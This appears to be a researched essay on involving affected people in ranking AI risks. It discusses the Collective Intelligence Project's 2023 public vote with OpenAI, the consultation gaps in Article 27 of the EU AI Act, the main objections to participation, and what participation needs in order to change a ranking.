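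### A public vote on AI risks

*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes a two-week exercise that included a vote. CIP, an American non-profit, ran the exercise in June 2023 with OpenAI as a "committed audience". OpenAI agreed to attend a discussion, consider the results and respond to them, but it didn't agree to follow them.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) recruited a sample of 1,000 Americans that matched the national census for age, gender, income and region. The published breakdown doesn't cover race, disability or language. CIP asked participants what they wanted to ensure to make AI safe for the public. A website showed them two possible answers at a time, and they chose the one they preferred or added their own. Each answer's score depended on how often participants chose it over the alternative.

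CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool, and participants wrote 44. CIP removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, as well as any it couldn't act on, such as one saying that humankind shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. Excluding such statements makes sense if the aim is to choose safety tests, as CIP planned, but it also meant that nobody could vote to reject AI altogether.

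These were the five most popular statements and three of the five least popular, in shortened form:

| What people wanted to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI, since overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI has controls for checking facts, detecting hate speech and planned violence, and refusing harmful questions | 64 |
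| People use AI to help and not to hurt | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
| People don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| Governments regulate AI models like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI can "run wild" without regulations | 20 |

Participants wrote all of the top five statements, although CIP wrote two-thirds of the pool. This result is a good argument for letting people add to a list before they rank it. It may also reflect the voting method, because broad statements that hardly anyone opposes do well when people compare statements in pairs. The vote didn't require participants to say what they would give up to make sure that AI helps people.

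CIP then sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged their scores. Oversight, understanding and governance came first. Misuse ranked highest among the specific risks, followed by poor or untruthful performance and then "advanced AI", which included systems taking over. Diversity and inclusion came eighth overall, and the category about who has access to AI and whom it affects came 14th. A representative group of the public therefore ranked AI takeover above unequal treatment, as many developers do.

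CIP presents overreliance as one of its main findings, but the evidence for it is mixed. The winning statement combines two requests, so the votes don't show which one people liked. The category about AI's effect on thinking skills ranked only 12th, though it contained just three statements, and attachment to chatbots ranked near the bottom.

The better evidence comes from a discussion between OpenAI and six participants, who could describe how a problem happens, which a score of 67 doesn't show. CIP contacted the first few people who had said they were interested, so the group wasn't representative, and it was too small to establish how common a problem is. One participant used ChatGPT every day and compared it to GPS, which had stopped people from memorising routes. "I see myself falling into that same trap," she said. Another worried that governments would rely on AI so heavily that people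 would lose control over their own lives.

CIP recommended that companies test for overreliance, monitor their models' effects after release, show that they enforce their rules against misuse, share data on how people use AI, explain the technology more clearly and create lasting forums for public input. In its published response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed "more thorough evaluation". It mentioned its existing work on overreliance, its grants to ten teams studying democratic input and its network of outside testers. It didn't promise a particular test, date or change in priorities.

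The exercise's influence is hard to find in OpenAI's later policy. The Preparedness Framework published later in 2023 didn't track overreliance, and neither list in the 2025 version includes it. Nor is it one of the four risks in the 2026 Frontier Governance Framework. Those documents cover only severe harms, so leaving it out didn't break a promise. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, but the exercise probably wasn't the main reason. The change fits CIP's recommendation, but it came two years later, after widely reported cases of chatbot users in distress, and it concerns attachment to chatbots, which voters had ranked near the bottom.

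### How different the rankings would be

Nobody seems to have asked affected people, developers and experts to rank the same list of AI harms, so it isn't clear how much participation would change the order. In the closest comparison, overreliance was in the public's top statement in 2023, while the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put it eighth among their concerns and 20th by severity. The comparison is loose because the two groups answered different questions more than two years apart. Losing a benefit because of an algorithm also didn't qualify anyone for the expert panel.

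There is better evidence that people from different groups judge the same AI output differently. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes research in which men rated a model's responses as less toxic than women did. Black participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did. So a ranking can depend on who does the rating, but members of a disadvantaged group won't always judge more harshly.

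### Article 27 of the AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act could bring affected people into risk assessment. It requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks for life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt. The council would have to do this assessment if it were in the EU. A private employer using the shared hiring tool generally wouldn't, even though recruitment is a high-risk use.

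The assessment has six parts:

1. how the organisation will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which people and groups the system is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority. In similar cases, the deployer may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the system's developer. This saves work, but a council could end up relying on a description of somebody else's applicants. The article doesn't require the deployer to rank the risks by importance, and it sets no level of harm at which the deployer must give up the system.

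Article 27 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to consult the people affected. Recital 96, in the Act's non-binding introduction, says only that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders". Ullstein and colleagues checked all 180 recitals and found 12 that mention some form of participation by the people who use or are subject to an AI system. In most of these, participation just means being informed. The only article that explicitly encourages stakeholders to participate concerns voluntary codes of conduct. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the lack of a binding requirement, the article's limited scope and its weak procedural safeguards.

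Data protection law goes slightly further. An organisation that assesses the privacy risks of processing personal data must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", though it could decide that asking them isn't appropriate. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, deployers may copy relevant parts of that assessment into the one required by Article 27. A council that had asked applicants about privacy could therefore include their answers.

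The European Union has postponed Article 27, along with Article 9, to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The EU's AI Office also has to write a questionnaire for deployers, which didn't yet exist when *Proposing PaFRIA* suggested a participatory version of the assessment. Asking deployers whom they had consulted wouldn't require them to consult anyone, but the authority would at least see if they left the answer blank. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, already has a stage for engaging stakeholders, though it is voluntary.

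### Objections to participation

People who take part in these exercises are often unrepresentative. They have free time and strong opinions, and those who most need to be there may be at work. How much this matters depends on what the organisation wants to learn. One applicant who can't understand a refusal letter, even an unusual one, is enough to show that the letter is a problem, but a vote on priorities needs a fair sample of the people affected.

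But even a representative vote can hide a minority's view. Suppose a benefits agency asks 1,000 applicants to compare harms in pairs, and 20 of them belong to the minority whose claims it wrongly refuses. If every applicant picks those refusals as the harm to fix in 40% of the comparisons, the refusals score 40. If the 20 pick them every time and the other applicants' answers stay the same, the score rises only to 41.2. The agency would do better to recruit extra members of the minority and report their answers separately. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* similarly warns that majority voting can erase minority viewpoints, and recommends recording disagreements where appropriate.

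Participation can also be unpaid labour, as when an organisation asks people to describe their worst experiences and uses their answers to improve a product without paying them. Organisations should pay participants, and this needn't cost much. If the council paid 20 applicants £25 an hour for four two-hour meetings, it would spend £4,000, or 0.2% of the £2 million that the screening system saves each year. It would have to make sure that the fees didn't reduce anyone's benefits. Paying participants doesn't settle who owns the result, though. The ACLU points out that the communities whose data companies collect are often the ones that AI systems harm most, and that even well-meant efforts to collect more diverse data can be exploitative.

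The most damaging objection is that consultation often changes nothing. Researchers use the term "participation washing" for cases where an organisation uses the appearance of participation to make its decisions look legitimate. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) counts 26 organisations whose guidance encourages participation as a way to share power over AI, and describes a gap between such guidance and what developers do. People have little influence even after a harm has occurred. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) looked at how companies and others responded to harms from AI. Affected users mostly appeared in public protests and lawsuits, and affected people who weren't users appeared even less often. Both groups were largely absent from responses such as compensation, changes to a system's design or new policies.

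This objection is strong when an organisation has already made its decision, and it would then be more honest to tell people the decision than to hold meetings about it. The objection is weaker against participation in general, because an organisation can commit in advance to responding to what people say. The council could promise, for example, either to budget for any harm that applicants rank in their top three or to publish its refusal.

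A general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of millions of users affects nearly everyone, so its developer can't consult everyone affected. CIP suggests convening the public most relevant to the question. A city would ask its residents about AI in local services, while a global body would need a much wider group. A developer could likewise choose a group for each harm. It could ask speakers of a dialect about speech recognition, the workers who label its training data about their conditions, and a national sample about questions such as how much risk from cyberattacks is tolerable. But a developer can only choose the right group for a harm it already knows about, so an open channel for comments is still useful, even though it gives people the least power.

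Some risks are too technical or too remote for anyone to know from experience. Nobody has lived through an AI-designed pandemic, and an applicant for housing benefit can't estimate how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes earlier research in which people thought most risks were unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. One of the six people who met with OpenAI found out only during the discussion that chatbots generally don't learn directly from their conversations.

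Experts should estimate probabilities and assess technical remedies, as the objection holds. But a ranking also depends on how bad an outcome would be, whether a benefit is worth the risk and who should bear that risk, and expertise in biology doesn't settle those questions. People can also care about remote risks without understanding the mechanism, as CIP's voters did when they ranked advanced AI above most other specific risks. Experts could describe the likely consequences and how much they disagree about them, then ask people what they would give up to reduce the risks. Some details about weapons would have to stay secret, so public participation will probably always count for less on weapons risks than in housing benefit.

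### What participation needs in order to change a ranking

The applicants have to be involved before the council decides what to examine. If the council has already limited the exercise to the software, they can't include the clerks' failure to read the files. CIP had a similar problem. It designed its exercise to choose tests for AI models, then found that people's main concerns were about oversight and governance, which such tests mostly can't measure.

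Applicants also need information that only the council has. If it tells them just that the system wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, which is within its 3% limit, they have little reason to object. If it also tells them that the rate is 8% for people who write in a second language, they might ask it to apply the 3% limit to every group. The system could then wrongly refuse at most 150 of the 5,000 second-language applicants each year, compared with 400 now. The council would have to treat a harm that it had classed as acceptable. Applicants would also need the clerks' error rates to judge whether dropping the system would help.

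The council should then publish its answer. For each harm the applicants raised, it could record what they asked for, what it decided, who decided and why. It could also publish its rankings from before and after the meetings side by side. If the two are identical, the council will have to explain why. Records like these from many organisations would help show whether participation changes rankings.

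People also need a way to appeal both individual decisions and the ranking itself. A refused applicant should be able to challenge the refusal and get a human decision, as the ACLU and the ACM committee members both wanted in some form. But that appeal corrects only one case and doesn't change the ranking. If the council rejects applicants' priorities for a poor reason, the applicants need someone outside the project, such as an ombudsman or a regulator, who can make the council reconsider. Article 27 calls for deployers to describe their complaint mechanisms, but it doesn't give anyone the right to complain about the order in which a deployer deals with its risks.
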